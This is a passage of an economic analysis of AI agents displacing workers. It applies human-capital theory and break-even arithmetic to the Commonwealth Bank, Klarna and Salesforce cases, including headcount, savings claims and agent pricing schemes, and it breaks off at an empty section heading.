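A firm can resell its servers as it can other machines, although the price drops as better chips appear, and some cloud providers let it transfer reserved capacity to another customer. Tokens normally leave nothing to resell, because on a metered plan the firm pays only for what it has used. If it has bought credits in advance or committed to a minimum spend, it may have unused credit left over, and whether it can transfer that credit or get a refund depends on the contract. The advantage of metered tokens over a salary is therefore that the firm can stop buying them at once without paying severance.

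### Hiring and training costs

Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, divided on-the-job training into two kinds. General training is just as useful to other employers, while specific training raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it. A claims handler's knowledge of insurance law is mostly general, but knowing which of the insurer's three databases has the correct address is specific.

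In Becker's theory, who pays for training depends on whether it is general or specific. Competition forces a firm to pay generally trained staff what other firms would pay them, so the firm gets no return on general training, and employees pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn. With specific training, each side risks losing its investment if the other ends the relationship, so they share the cost and the return. The firm pays somewhat more than the employee could earn elsewhere, to discourage them from leaving. Becker also counted spending on recruiting and interviewing as a specific investment, because it loses its value when the employee leaves.

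He borrowed an example from Marshall. A head clerk may know a firm's people and affairs so well that his departure would cost it several times his salary. He might not get half that salary elsewhere, because his knowledge is useless to other firms. The market price of his skill is then far below its value to his employer, and dismissing him would hurt both sides.

The economist Walter Oi made a related argument in 1962, in an article that Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016) quotes at length. He called labor a quasi-fixed factor of production. Wages vary with the amount of work, but a firm also pays a fixed cost for each person it takes on, partly for recruiting and partly for training, which includes the time that experienced staff spend teaching. In Oi's *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* (1983) the rule for hiring is

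V = W + q

V is the value the employee produces in a year, W is the yearly cost of employing them, and q is the hiring and training cost spread over the time they are expected to stay, with interest. The firm can't recover the hiring and training cost once it has spent it, so it keeps the employee as long as V is greater than W.

Suppose hiring and training an office worker costs $20,000, the person will stay five years, and the interest rate is 5%. Then q is about $4,620 a year. With a loaded cost of $65,600 a year, the firm hires only if the work is worth at least $70,220 a year, but keeps someone it already employs as long as the work is worth more than $65,600. If dismissal costs $15,000, or about $3,460 a year over the same period, the firm keeps the person until the value of the work falls below roughly $62,100 a year.

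If an agent reduces the value of a job to $64,000, the firm would therefore not replace someone who leaves, but would still keep the person who has the job now. This is one reason to expect AI to reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. The firm also can't recover the money it spends connecting an agent to its systems, so afterwards it compares only the running costs, which favors whichever worker it already has, human or agent.

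Oi reported that tests had generally confirmed the theory, with lower turnover in occupations where fixed costs were a larger share of the total. *An Examination of Firms' Employment Costs*, which used 1982 data from US firms, also found that higher hiring, training and firing costs were associated with lower turnover, fewer vacancies and longer hours. But in 1983 Oi argued that firm-specific skill matters only in large firms, with a thousand or more employees. He thought smaller firms use general-purpose equipment and people with general skills. Many large firms now use the same office software as other firms, so their employees' skills may also be more general than they were in 1983.

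### The value of waiting

Becker's theory also explains why firms keep trained staff through a slump. If demand is likely to recover, a firm that lays people off may lose them to other employers and have to train replacements, so keeping them can be worthwhile even while their work is worth less than their wages. A firm that has just introduced an agent has a similar problem, because it doesn't yet know whether the agent will keep doing the work well enough.

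It can dismiss the employee now, or run the agent alongside the employee for a while and then decide. Waiting costs the salary for the length of the trial. Dismissing too early costs the firm the severance it needn't have paid, the cost of hiring and training a replacement, and the damage done in the meantime, such as overtime and lost customers. The firm should wait if

chance that the dismissal is a mistake × cost of the mistake > salary during the trial

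Suppose a mistake costs $50,000, made up of $15,000 for the dismissal, $20,000 for a replacement and $15,000 for the damage. For an employee with a loaded cost of $65,600 a year:

| Length of trial | Salary during the trial | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $5,467 | 11% |
| Three months | $16,400 | 33% |
| Six months | $32,800 | 66% |

How quickly the firm can evaluate an agent matters as much as how confident the firm is. If an agent drafts hundreds of letters a day, the firm can see its weaknesses within weeks. The firm may need a year to evaluate one that helps with annual accounts, and by then waiting will have cost more than the mistake would have. The calculation also assumes the trial gives a lasting answer, which it won't if the workload changes afterwards.

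Attrition is a cheap way to wait, because the firm pays no severance and can resume hiring replacements if the agent performs poorly. But the people who leave aren't always the ones whose jobs the agent has taken over.

### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. The bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports.

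Even if that number was right, it doesn't obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week are paid for 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill all their time only if each call took 51 minutes. At ten minutes a call, including notes, the bot would have saved about 330 hours, or roughly nine people's work. Call staff also need time for breaks, training and waiting between calls, so the number of jobs saved would be higher than nine, but probably not 45. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later.

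The staff gave a quite different account. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. Both accounts could be true if the bot took 2,000 calls a week while total calls grew by more than that. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call volumes.

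In August, before the next hearing, the bank reversed its decision. The union's account is partisan, but the bank itself told HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the union, managers had failed to consider that the increase in calls would continue for several months. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. It also began a full review of its internal processes, The Market Online reported.

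The bank could still fix its mistake relatively cheaply, because it could offer people their existing jobs and apparently did not have to recruit and train 45 new people. During the dispute, it had several weeks to see that calls weren't falling, much as it would have in a trial. It still had to pay anyone who chose to leave, and some staff who had worked there for decades had spent those weeks expecting to lose their income.

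### A dismissal rule and a simulated labor market

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, gives a simple rule for when a firm replaces a person. If an AI worker that can do the job is available, the firm dismisses the person when

(w − c) × 12 > firing cost

where w is the person's wage per period, c is the AI's cost per period and 12 is the number of periods the firm looks ahead. The saving over that time must exceed the cost of the dismissal.

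Suppose a period is a month and an office worker costs $5,467 a month. If the AI costs 70% as much, replacing the worker saves the firm $1,640 a month, or $19,680 over a year. That is more than a firing cost of two months' pay, about $10,930, so the firm dismisses the worker. If the AI costs 90% as much, the firm saves only $6,560 over the year and keeps the worker. The firm breaks even over the year when the AI costs five sixths of the salary. A firm that looked only six months ahead would keep the worker in both cases.

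The rule treats the saving as certain. Suppose instead that the agent has a 20% chance of failing at once, in which case the firm pays $35,000 for a replacement and the damage. The expected saving in the 70% case then falls to $15,744. Subtracting the $7,000 expected cost of failure leaves $8,744, which no longer covers the firing cost.

Fofanah put the rule into a simulated labor market with 300 people and 25 firms, each with eight positions at the start. AI workers enter partway through and apply for jobs alongside people. A person finds openings slowly, through a formula that limits how many job seekers and vacancies meet in each period, whereas an AI worker without a job applies to five firms every period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, choose the person if the costs are equal, and add positions when expansion looks profitable. Wages never change. Fofanah ran each version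 30 times, with and without AI, and compared the results. With the wage taken as 1 and a firing cost of 2, they were:

| AI cost as a share of the wage | Saving over 12 periods | Dismissals per run | Fall in number of people employed | Rise in unemployment rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6 | 22 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 22 | 20.9 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0 | 22.4 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 9.2 |

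Firms stop dismissing people when AI costs between 80% and 90% of the wage, as the rule predicts, yet fewer people have jobs when AI is expensive than when it is cheap. Cheap AI leads firms to grow, and people get some of the new positions. There are 312 positions in total when AI costs 70% of the wage, compared with 277 when it costs the same as the wage. The result depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. With AI at 70% of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 points when demand responded weakly and by 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, when it responded very strongly.

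Fofanah also raised the firing cost to 8, which ended dismissals. AI at 70% of the wage still left 5.0 fewer people employed, because it filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. The high firing cost therefore prevented more than half of the job losses, and the rest came from reduced hiring. This fits Oi's theory, in which a firm can decline to hire someone it would not dismiss.

The result for equal costs is much less convincing. A firm that saves nothing has little reason to prefer an agent to a suitable person. In practice, managers decide whether to buy software, but in the simulation AI workers apply for vacancies, and their advantage is availability. Limiting them to one application per period still left a rise of 8.5 points, but they applied in every period without having to search for openings. Each of them also fills a whole position, while real agents take over tasks.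 Fofanah says that the parameters are stylized and that the results show a mechanism but don't estimate its size in real markets.

### What a worker can't sell

In the simulation, 94% of the dismissed workers found another job at some point. The simulation keeps wages fixed, so it can't show whether those jobs paid less. Lower pay may be the larger loss for someone whose skill an agent has made common.

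If a translator who earns $50,000 a year has to accept $40,000 for the remaining fifteen years of a career, the lost income is worth about $104,000 today at 5% interest. The translator has no asset to sell to recover any of it. Oi quotes the economist J. M. Clark, who wrote in 1923 that specialized training is like fixed capital that is useful in one occupation and can't be moved to another.

A machine's owner can lose money in the same way, because a better machine lowers the second-hand price of the old one. But the owner can sell before that happens, and an investor can own small shares of many companies in different industries. Most people have one main occupation and can't exchange half a career in translation for half a career in plumbing. Becker called investment in specific training very illiquid and thought people would therefore demand a higher return on it.

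Employers can take on some of the risk. Oi describes theories in which a firm offers steady pay and secure employment, and workers in return accept a lower wage than they would demand for unstable work. No written contract enforces this bargain. The firm honors it to protect its reputation, so workers have little protection if the firm may soon close or no longer expects to hire many people. A large permanent fall in the need for human work would weaken the incentive to honor the bargain in the firms where workers had relied on it.

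A firing cost of two months' pay covers only the firm's own losses, not the costs that fall on others. In a comment on the Uneasy Money post, Tom Walker points out that Clark's main concern was the cost of supporting workers whether or not they have jobs, part of which employers pass on to society when they lay people off.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI to make some expertise more valuable and some less. Many people's expertise could lose value while a few people's gains it. AI could also lower the barriers to work in fields such as law, health care and software, so that more people with suitable training and tools can do it. These newcomers would gain, but those who paid for the old, scarcer qualification may lose.

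### When the firm keeps a copy of the skill

Becker argued that workers automatically own their skills because nobody can use a skill without its owner's permission. AI weakens that argument. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) point out in *Labor as Capital* that firms have traditionally had to rent expertise by employing the person who has it. Now a firm can record how its best staff handle calls or process expenses and train an AI system on the recordings. It then owns a version of their expertise that it can use in every office at once and keep when they leave. The firm could in principle license or sell such a system.

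US law mostly lets firms do this. Employees generally have no explicit rights over data about their work, and their employer owns the copyright in what they produce on the job. Some have negotiated protection. The Screen Actors Guild's 2023 contract, for example, bars studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent. Outside employment, some companies buy data directly from experts. Rutgers describes a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol of how these companies see the future of expert work. An expert who supplies such data sells something like a copy of their skill, which may then compete with them.

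Much of what employees know is still known only to them. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers in early 2025, and more than 80% said they knew things about areas such as client relations and project management that their employer had not written down. A firm that dismisses an employee loses access to this knowledge, a separation cost that doesn't appear on any invoice.

The survey also tested how people react to learning that firms can train AI on data collected by monitoring employees. Everyone watched a two-minute video about AI at work, but only one randomly chosen group was told this. That group scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge and 19% higher on an index of working more slowly or evading monitoring, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Both indexes measured what people said they would do. When Cullen and colleagues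 asked for permission to train an AI on the survey answers themselves, which had real stakes, the informed group was only about 3% less willing. The participants came from an online survey platform, and 72% said they managed someone, so they don't represent office workers in general.

Cullen and colleagues then modeled the conflict over two periods. In the first, workers choose how much of their knowledge to reveal, and the firm trains an AI on what they reveal. In the second, the AI lets the firm produce something even if a position stays empty, so the firm can bargain wages down. Workers who foresee this reveal less, which reduces output immediately and makes the AI worse. The loss can leave the firm worse off than it would have been without AI, in which case it would gain by committing not to train on its employees' data.

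The most popular remedy in the survey was a right for each worker to sell their own data, which 70% supported. In the model this can backfire, because one worker's data can replace another's. Suppose two people know the same things, and an AI trained on either one's records is worth $100,000 to the firm. If one refuses to sell, the firm can use the other's records, so neither can charge much. If they own the data jointly, the firm gets nothing unless both agree, so they can bargain for a share of the $100,000. In the model, collective ownership leaves both the firm and the workers better off than without AI, though the model assumes that the workers have no disagreements with one another.

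## Klarna: an AI assistant in place of outsourced customer service

Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for its buy-now-pay-later loans. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, who worked for other companies. By late 2025 Klarna had also shrunk its own staff to about half the 2022 level, but that decline began before the assistant existed. People often merge these two facts and say that Klarna replaced half its employees with a chatbot.

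### The hiring freeze

Klarna laid off about 800 people in 2022, after investors had turned against companies like it. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, its chief executive and co-founder, says in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that none of those laid off were customer service agents and that the layoffs had nothing to do with AI.

In October 2023 Klarna stopped recruiting. In ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*, Siemiatkowski says people stay about five years, so 20% leave every year. According to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024), headcount fell by 22% in about a year, to 3,500, mostly through attrition. That is close to the usual 20%, so Klarna would have needed few dismissals.

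It is harder to say how much AI had to do with the freeze. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had explained it to staff at the time as a way to do more with less, so he was at least counting on AI. But the assistant launched four months later, and Klarna had other reasons to save money, since it lost $244 million in 2023 and was preparing to go public. In December 2024 Siemiatkowski said about 200 people were using AI for their core work. If about 1,000 people had left by then, their colleagues probably took over or dropped much of their work, although lighter use of AI may have helped too.

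### The work of 700 agents

The assistant runs on OpenAI's models. In its first month it handled 2.3 million conversations in 23 countries, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, according to CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off* (2024). Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Siemiatkowski said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, though this and the other results come from Klarna's own measurements.

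Klarna buys its customer service from outside suppliers, and Siemiatkowski said the agents "are not employees". The average number Klarna needed had fallen from 3,000 to a little more than 2,000. The 700 are therefore full-time equivalents that Klarna stopped buying from its suppliers. HubSpot's *What Klarna's AI Assistant Accomplished* reports that Klarna used four or five large suppliers with over 650,000 people between them. Companies of that size could have moved 700 people to other customers' accounts or let them go, and Klarna did not say in its announcement which happened.

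The assistant handled two thirds of the chats but reduced the number of agents by less than a quarter. Agents presumably also answer phone calls and emails, and the chats left for them probably take longer. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". It repeated Klarna's documentation without making anything up, then quickly passed him to a person. He thought it worked as a filter in front of human support.

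The number 700 also depends on how Klarna converts conversations into working time. Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 gives about 3,300 per agent per month. At 160 hours a month, an agent could spend only about three minutes on each, far less than the eleven minutes that customers used to need. The difference may arise because agents handle several chats at once, or because some of the conversations would never have reached an agent without the assistant. Using eleven minutes would have given Klarna a much larger number, so 700 doesn't look inflated.

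Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024). Siemiatkowski told CBS News that this was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them. The figure therefore doesn't measure a fall in spending from the year before.

At the first month's rate, the assistant would have handled about 27.6 million conversations in a year, so $40 million works out at about $1.45 per conversation, which is roughly the human cost each one avoided. HubSpot quotes Siemiatkowski as saying the assistant cost $2–3 million to deploy, or about ten cents per conversation over one year. Even if running costs were several times higher, using the assistant for simple questions would easily meet the break-even condition, unless poor answers drove customers away.

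### The admission of May 2025

In February 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that people do. In May he told the same outlet that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organized its service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna would now invest in human support and make sure customers could always reach a person.

Klarna began recruiting freelance agents in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". They would choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. He hoped to recruit some of them from Klarna's customers. Klarna had two of these agents at the time of the announcement. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from recruiting the freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and that "we're very much still AI-first".

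It isn't clear what had got worse, because Klarna reported in the same month that customer satisfaction had held steady after the launch. That report, covered by Customer Experience Dive (2025), also put customer service costs at $0.19 per transaction in the first quarter of 2025, down 40% from $0.32 two years earlier. Average satisfaction can stay level while people with unusual problems get worse service, because most questions are simple. That November, Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't deal with complicated questions. Siemiatkowski may also have meant the human service that Klarna bought cheaply from its suppliers, since he went straight on to discuss the quality of human support.

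He had already told CBS News in 2024 that customers should still be able to choose a human agent.

### Dividing $60 million by 853

Six months after the admission, Klarna (2025) said on its third-quarter earnings call that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million. The company did not say over what period it had saved that amount.

Dividing the $60 million saving by 853 full-time equivalents gives about $70,300 each. If the $60 million is an annual saving, Klarna pays its suppliers about $70,300 less each year for the work of one full-time agent. If it is the total since the launch in February 2024, it covers about nineteen months to the end of September 2025, and the annual saving is about $38 million. That is about $44,400 a year per full-time equivalent, or $48,800 if the assistant's workload over those months averaged halfway between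 700 and 853.

The earlier announcement helps somewhat in choosing between the two. It implied savings of $57,100 per full-time equivalent for 2024. If both savings figures are annual, the additional 153 full-time equivalents saved another $20 million, or about $131,000 each. That is about twice the loaded cost of the average American office worker, which is hard to believe for outsourced call-centre work. Either the $60 million covers more than a year, or Klarna is counting something besides agents' time, such as lower prices from its suppliers.

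Whichever period is right, the quotient is not a salary, because a supplier's price also covers its managers, offices and profit, and the agent may have earned far less. Nor is it Klarna's gain from each full-time equivalent. If Klarna calculated the $60 million as it did the $40 million, by comparing supplier spending with a budget, the costs of inference and of the engineers who maintain the assistant still have to be subtracted. The 853 are not people Klarna dismissed, so the $60 million doesn't belong in any calculation of what it saved by reducing its own staff.

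### Customer service costs in the accounts

Klarna reports customer service and operations as a single cost. Fintech Takes (2025) gives the annual figures from Klarna's IPO filing, and the later figures come from Klarna's financial results.

| Period | Customer service and operations | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | $72 million |
| 2023 | $240 million | $60 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | $51 million |
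| First half of 2025 | $102 million | $51 million |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | $56 million |

Fintech Takes points out that the cost fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, and by $37 million in 2024. The cost was already falling, so some of the 2024 fall might have happened without the assistant. The fall in cost per transaction has the same problem, because it is measured from early 2023, a year before the launch.

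The cost has risen since then. Klarna (2025) reported $53 million for the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier, in the same results in which it claimed a $60 million saving. A rising cost is compatible with a saving if the business grew enough. In the first half of 2026, Klarna spent 10% more on customer service and operations than a year before, on 35% more revenue (Klarna, 2026). If the assistant was saving $60 million a year, the cost for those six months would have been about $142 million without it. But nobody outside Klarna can check the saving, because that requires knowing how many agents Klarna would otherwise have paid for.

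A rough calculation suggests that the cost per transaction has stopped falling. Klarna reported 3.4 million transactions a day in its release for the third quarter of 2025 and 3.8 million in its release for the second quarter of 2026 (Klarna, 2026). Dividing each quarter's costs by its transaction volume gives about $0.17 in both cases. The volumes are rounded, and Klarna may calculate its own $0.19 differently. Still, the result is consistent with the assistant taking over the easy questions in its first months and progress on the rest being slower.

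### Fewer employees and higher pay

Klarna's own headcount fell 47%, from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Resultsense (2025), which took its figures from the Guardian. Siemiatkowski gave a larger fall, from 7,400 to about 3,000, in HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. The higher starting point probably dates from before the 2022 layoffs, in which case "without layoffs" in the title describes only the later part of the decline.

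Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the Swedish holding company and its subsidiaries, has the most detail. The number of employees, not counting consultants, fell from 3,422 to 2,795 during 2025. Over the year 740 people left, a turnover rate of 22%, which again is close to the 20% that Siemiatkowski considers normal. The report doesn't separate resignations from dismissals. Because headcount fell by only 627, Klarna must have hired at least a hundred people, so the hiring freeze was not total.

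The number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39%, against 13% for those aged 31 to 50. Some of the younger group turned 31, and a firm that hardly recruits will also lose young staff fastest because few new ones join. The number of managers fell by 29% and the number of other employees by 14%, which looks more like the removal of layers of management than an agent taking over routine tasks.

Klarna gave much of the money it saved to the people who stayed. Average pay per employee rose from $126,000 to $203,000 while headcount nearly halved. Payroll, calculated as average pay times headcount, fell only 15%, from about $696 million to $590 million. At the old average pay, employing 2,620 fewer people would have saved $330 million, so higher average pay offset about two thirds of the saving. Siemiatkowski had told investors that employees would see some of the gains from AI in their pay,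 to give them a reason to help achieve those gains.

Not all of the 61% increase in average pay went to individuals as raises. Finextra (2025) reports that technology staff went from 36% of employees in 2022 to 52% in early 2025, and they usually cost more than other staff. If they earned twice as much as everyone else, this shift would have raised average pay by only about 12%.

Klarna's most heavily advertised number is revenue per employee, which Klarna (2026) put at $1.24 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, 3.6 times the 2022 level. Revenue roughly doubled over that time, so the figure would have roughly doubled even if nobody had left. It also excludes outsourced agents, so the assistant's best-documented achievement, doing the work of 853 agents, has no direct effect on it. Adding the roughly 2,000 agents Klarna needed in 2024 to its 2,907 employees would lower the $1.1 million it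 reported for the third quarter of 2025 to about $650,000.

### Reversal or adjustment

Leggett regards 2025 as a reversal. She told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs without considering the long-term effect of bad service on customers, and called it almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". She also wondered whether the savings had been partly for show, since they coincided with preparations for the September 2025 share sale. Her suspicion is reasonable, because Klarna's valuation had dropped from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, and its owners stood to gain a lot if investors believed the bank could grow without hiring.

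Siemiatkowski conceded that Klarna had put too much emphasis on cost. He had spent a year promoting the AI system and had little to gain by saying that quality suffered, so this admission deserves more weight than his earlier boasts.

Klarna's later numbers look more like an adjustment than a reversal. The assistant's workload rose from 700 to 853 full-time equivalents by the end of the third quarter of 2025. Klarna lost another 627 employees over the year in which it was supposedly hiring people again, and the freelance scheme had started with two agents. Headlines about Klarna going back to humans were therefore misleading about the scale of the change, even if they were right that management had changed its mind about service. On the November earnings call, Siemiatkowski said he didn't believe hiring was the right approach, apart from small exceptions.

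In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) highlighted customers, merchants and margins on transactions, but not headcount or the assistant. It called itself a network for everyday finance, whereas a year earlier it had called itself an "AI-powered digital bank". Revenue was $1,009 million, up 12%, with an adjusted operating profit of $21 million and a net loss of $65 million, which was $30 million smaller than a year earlier. Klarna's finances were improving, but mostly for reasons other than customer service, which costs it a little over 5% of revenue. Even the full $60 million would be about 1.5% of a year's revenue at the 2026 level.

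The evidence that AI displaced outsourced work is fairly good. Klarna counted the assistant's conversations, needed fewer agents and expected to underspend its supplier budget, and its costs have since grown much more slowly than its revenue. The suppliers lost the work, and Customer Experience Dive was probably wrong to write that Klarna had laid off its own customer service representatives. The evidence that AI shrank Klarna's own payroll is much weaker. Klarna was losing money, had stopped hiring before the assistant launched and planned to keep shrinking, to about 2,000 people according to Jersey Evening Post's *Klarna plans to nearly halve workforce as AI replaces human jobs*. With 20% turnover, a hiring freeze would have halved its staff in about three years with or without an assistant. AI may have made it possible for Klarna to keep growing while its staff shrank, but the accounts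 don't separate that effect from those of a simpler organization, better-paid engineers and fewer managers.

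## Salesforce: fewer support staff at a company that sells agents

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. Since late 2024 it has also sold Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that answer customers' questions. In August 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had reduced the company's support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads", as Mitchell (2025) reports in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*. By then, agents built on Agentforce were handling about half of customers' conversations with the company. Klarna's assistant took work from outside suppliers, whereas Benioff was describing cuts to his own support department. He also wanted other companies to buy Agentforce.

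### Where the 4,000 went

Salesforce has not published the number of support staff it dismissed. In a statement to UC Today for *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs*, it said it was handling fewer support cases, no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles, and had moved "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. According to iAfrica, it declined to specify what had happened to the thousands of others. In a later article about retraining its support engineers, Salesforce also says it moved hundreds of people and did not replace some who left, but gives no number of dismissals.

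Attrition and internal moves probably don't account for all 4,000 jobs. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* puts the whole reduction within eight months. If support staff left at 20% a year, the rate Klarna considers normal, about 1,200 of the 9,000 would have gone in that time. "Hundreds" of moves means fewer than 1,000, so at least 1,800 of the lost jobs remain unexplained, or 1,200 if the reduction took a full year. To cut 4,000 jobs in eight months without dismissals, Salesforce would have needed attrition of about 50% a year. Otherwise, it dismissed a lot of people, or the 9,000 included contractors whose contracts it ended.

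In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Salesforce (2026) lists $658 million of restructuring and acquisition-related costs, enough to pay severance to thousands of people. But the sum also covers cuts in other departments and the cost of buying other companies, including the data-management firm Informatica, so it doesn't show how much, if any, went to severance for support staff.

In April 2026 LatestLY reported that Salesforce had explained the 4,000 roles differently, as part of a planned redeployment, mainly from support to sales. Benioff had said something similar on the podcast, talking of putting "those heads into sales", according to NewsNation's *AI has enabled Salesforce to slash 4K support roles*. This contradicts the "hundreds" if "heads" means people, but not if it means budgeted positions. Salesforce could have closed 4,000 support posts and opened a similar number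 in sales, mostly for new recruits. Total headcount would then hardly change, but most of the support engineers would still have lost their jobs or left.

### How much work the agents took over

By August 2025 Salesforce's AI agents had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, and its human staff had handled about as many over the same period, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. Benioff said customers were almost equally satisfied with both. Salesforce later reported that the AI agents had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of questions. By June 2026 it was reporting 4.3 million inquiries with 70% resolved, or about three million.

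At 160 hours a month each, 4,000 people would work about 5.1 million hours in eight months. If the agents resolved 63% of their first 1.5 million conversations, they closed about 945,000 cases. Each case would have had to save a person 5.4 hours to account for 4,000 full-time jobs. That figure would drop to about 1.4 hours if the monthly volume had doubled from its average by August and support staff spent only half their time on cases. That is still long for questions that an agent can settle, although support for business software is more technical than most customer service.

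The figure for Salesforce's internal help desk is much smaller. Salesforce (2025) reported that agents answering its own employees' questions about IT and benefits had saved $57,000 in the first two months and resolved 9,500 cases. If both numbers cover the same period, the agents saved $6 per case, about ten minutes of work at the average cost of American office support staff. Customers' questions presumably take longer than ten minutes, but the agents probably took over only part of the work of the 4,000 support staff.

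Support costs also fell less than headcount. Shein (2025), in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, reports Benioff's claim that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of the year, whereas headcount had fallen by 44%. Both figures can be right. If people left at an even pace over eight months, the average headcount was about 7,000, or 22% below the starting level, and the agents also cost money to run.

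### Paying per conversation, per action or per resolution

Companies that buy Agentforce for customer service don't pay for tokens directly. Salesforce pays for the inference and charges its customers for larger units. At first it charged $2 per conversation, regardless of length. In May 2025 Salesforce (2025) added a price per action, a single step such as looking up an order or updating a record. An action normally uses 20 credits, which cost ten cents at $500 per 100,000 credits. In the examples in *Agentforce Pricing*, telling a customer where an order is takes two actions and costs 20 cents, while scheduling a technician's visit takes five and costs 50 cents.

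In July 2026 Salesforce began selling Help Agent, a ready-made customer service agent, for $2 per resolution. The company charges only when the agent resolves an issue from start to finish, not when the customer asks for a person or leaves unhappy. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* reports that the older prices remain available.

Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy Fin, a competitor formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. It expects to complete the purchase by the end of January 2027. Intercom launched its agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution, about half of what Salesforce now charges for Help Agent. Salesforce (2026) reports that Fin's agents resolve an average of 76% of the support requests they receive.

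The choice of pricing scheme matters most when an agent fails often. Salesforce's own agents resolve 70% of inquiries, but the company says in its annual report that an agent at Southwest Airlines resolves 20% of 20 million yearly requests. Some of those requests may never reach the agent, in which case its success rate is higher. The table shows the bill for 1,000 conversations at both rates.

| Price | Bill at 70% resolved | Cost per resolution | Bill at 20% resolved | Cost per resolution | Who pays for failed attempts |
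|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per conversation | $2,000 | $2.86 | $2,000 | $10.00 | Buyer |
| $0.10 per action, five actions each | $500 | $0.71 | $500 | $2.50 | Buyer |
| $2 per resolution | $1,400 | $2.00 | $400 | $2.00 | Salesforce |

If a support case costs a firm $6 in staff time, as the help desk figures suggest, an agent priced at $2 per conversation must resolve more than a third of cases to pay for itself. At a 70% success rate, the firm spends $2 to avoid $4.20 of work, but at 20% it avoids only $1.20. At $2 per resolution, the firm saves $4 on every case the agent resolves, whatever the success rate. Both prices are too high for very cheap support. Klarna saved only about $1.45 per conversation, so it would have lost money at $2 per conversation.

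Paying per action is usually cheaper than paying per resolution. At a 70% success rate, 1,000 conversations cost $1,400 when paying per resolution, which would buy 14 actions per conversation, far more than in any of Salesforce's examples. Buyers pay the difference partly to avoid being charged when the agent fails. The difference also covers some services that a buyer of credits may have to pay for separately, such as Data 360, Salesforce's data store, which CXM reports is unmetered during a Help Agent conversation.

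Paying per resolution still leaves the firm with some of the costs of failure. Under all three schemes, the firm pays the employee who takes over when the agent fails, and it may lose a customer who has already wasted ten minutes. It also pays $2 for a wrong answer if the customer leaves satisfied and discovers the mistake later. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions, most likely over the meaning of "resolved".

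The pricing schemes also give Salesforce different incentives. When it charges per action, it earns more if an agent takes more actions to finish a task. When it charges per resolution, it pays for the tokens used in failed attempts, so it has a reason to give up early on difficult customers and to count doubtful cases as resolved. Peter Chittum, an editor at the news site Salesforce Ben, thinks charging per resolution is viable only if tokens are cheap and the agent succeeds often. Benioff told investors in August 2026 that Salesforce has kept several schemes on sale because customers prefer different ones (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*).

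### Layoffs, engineers and salespeople in 2026

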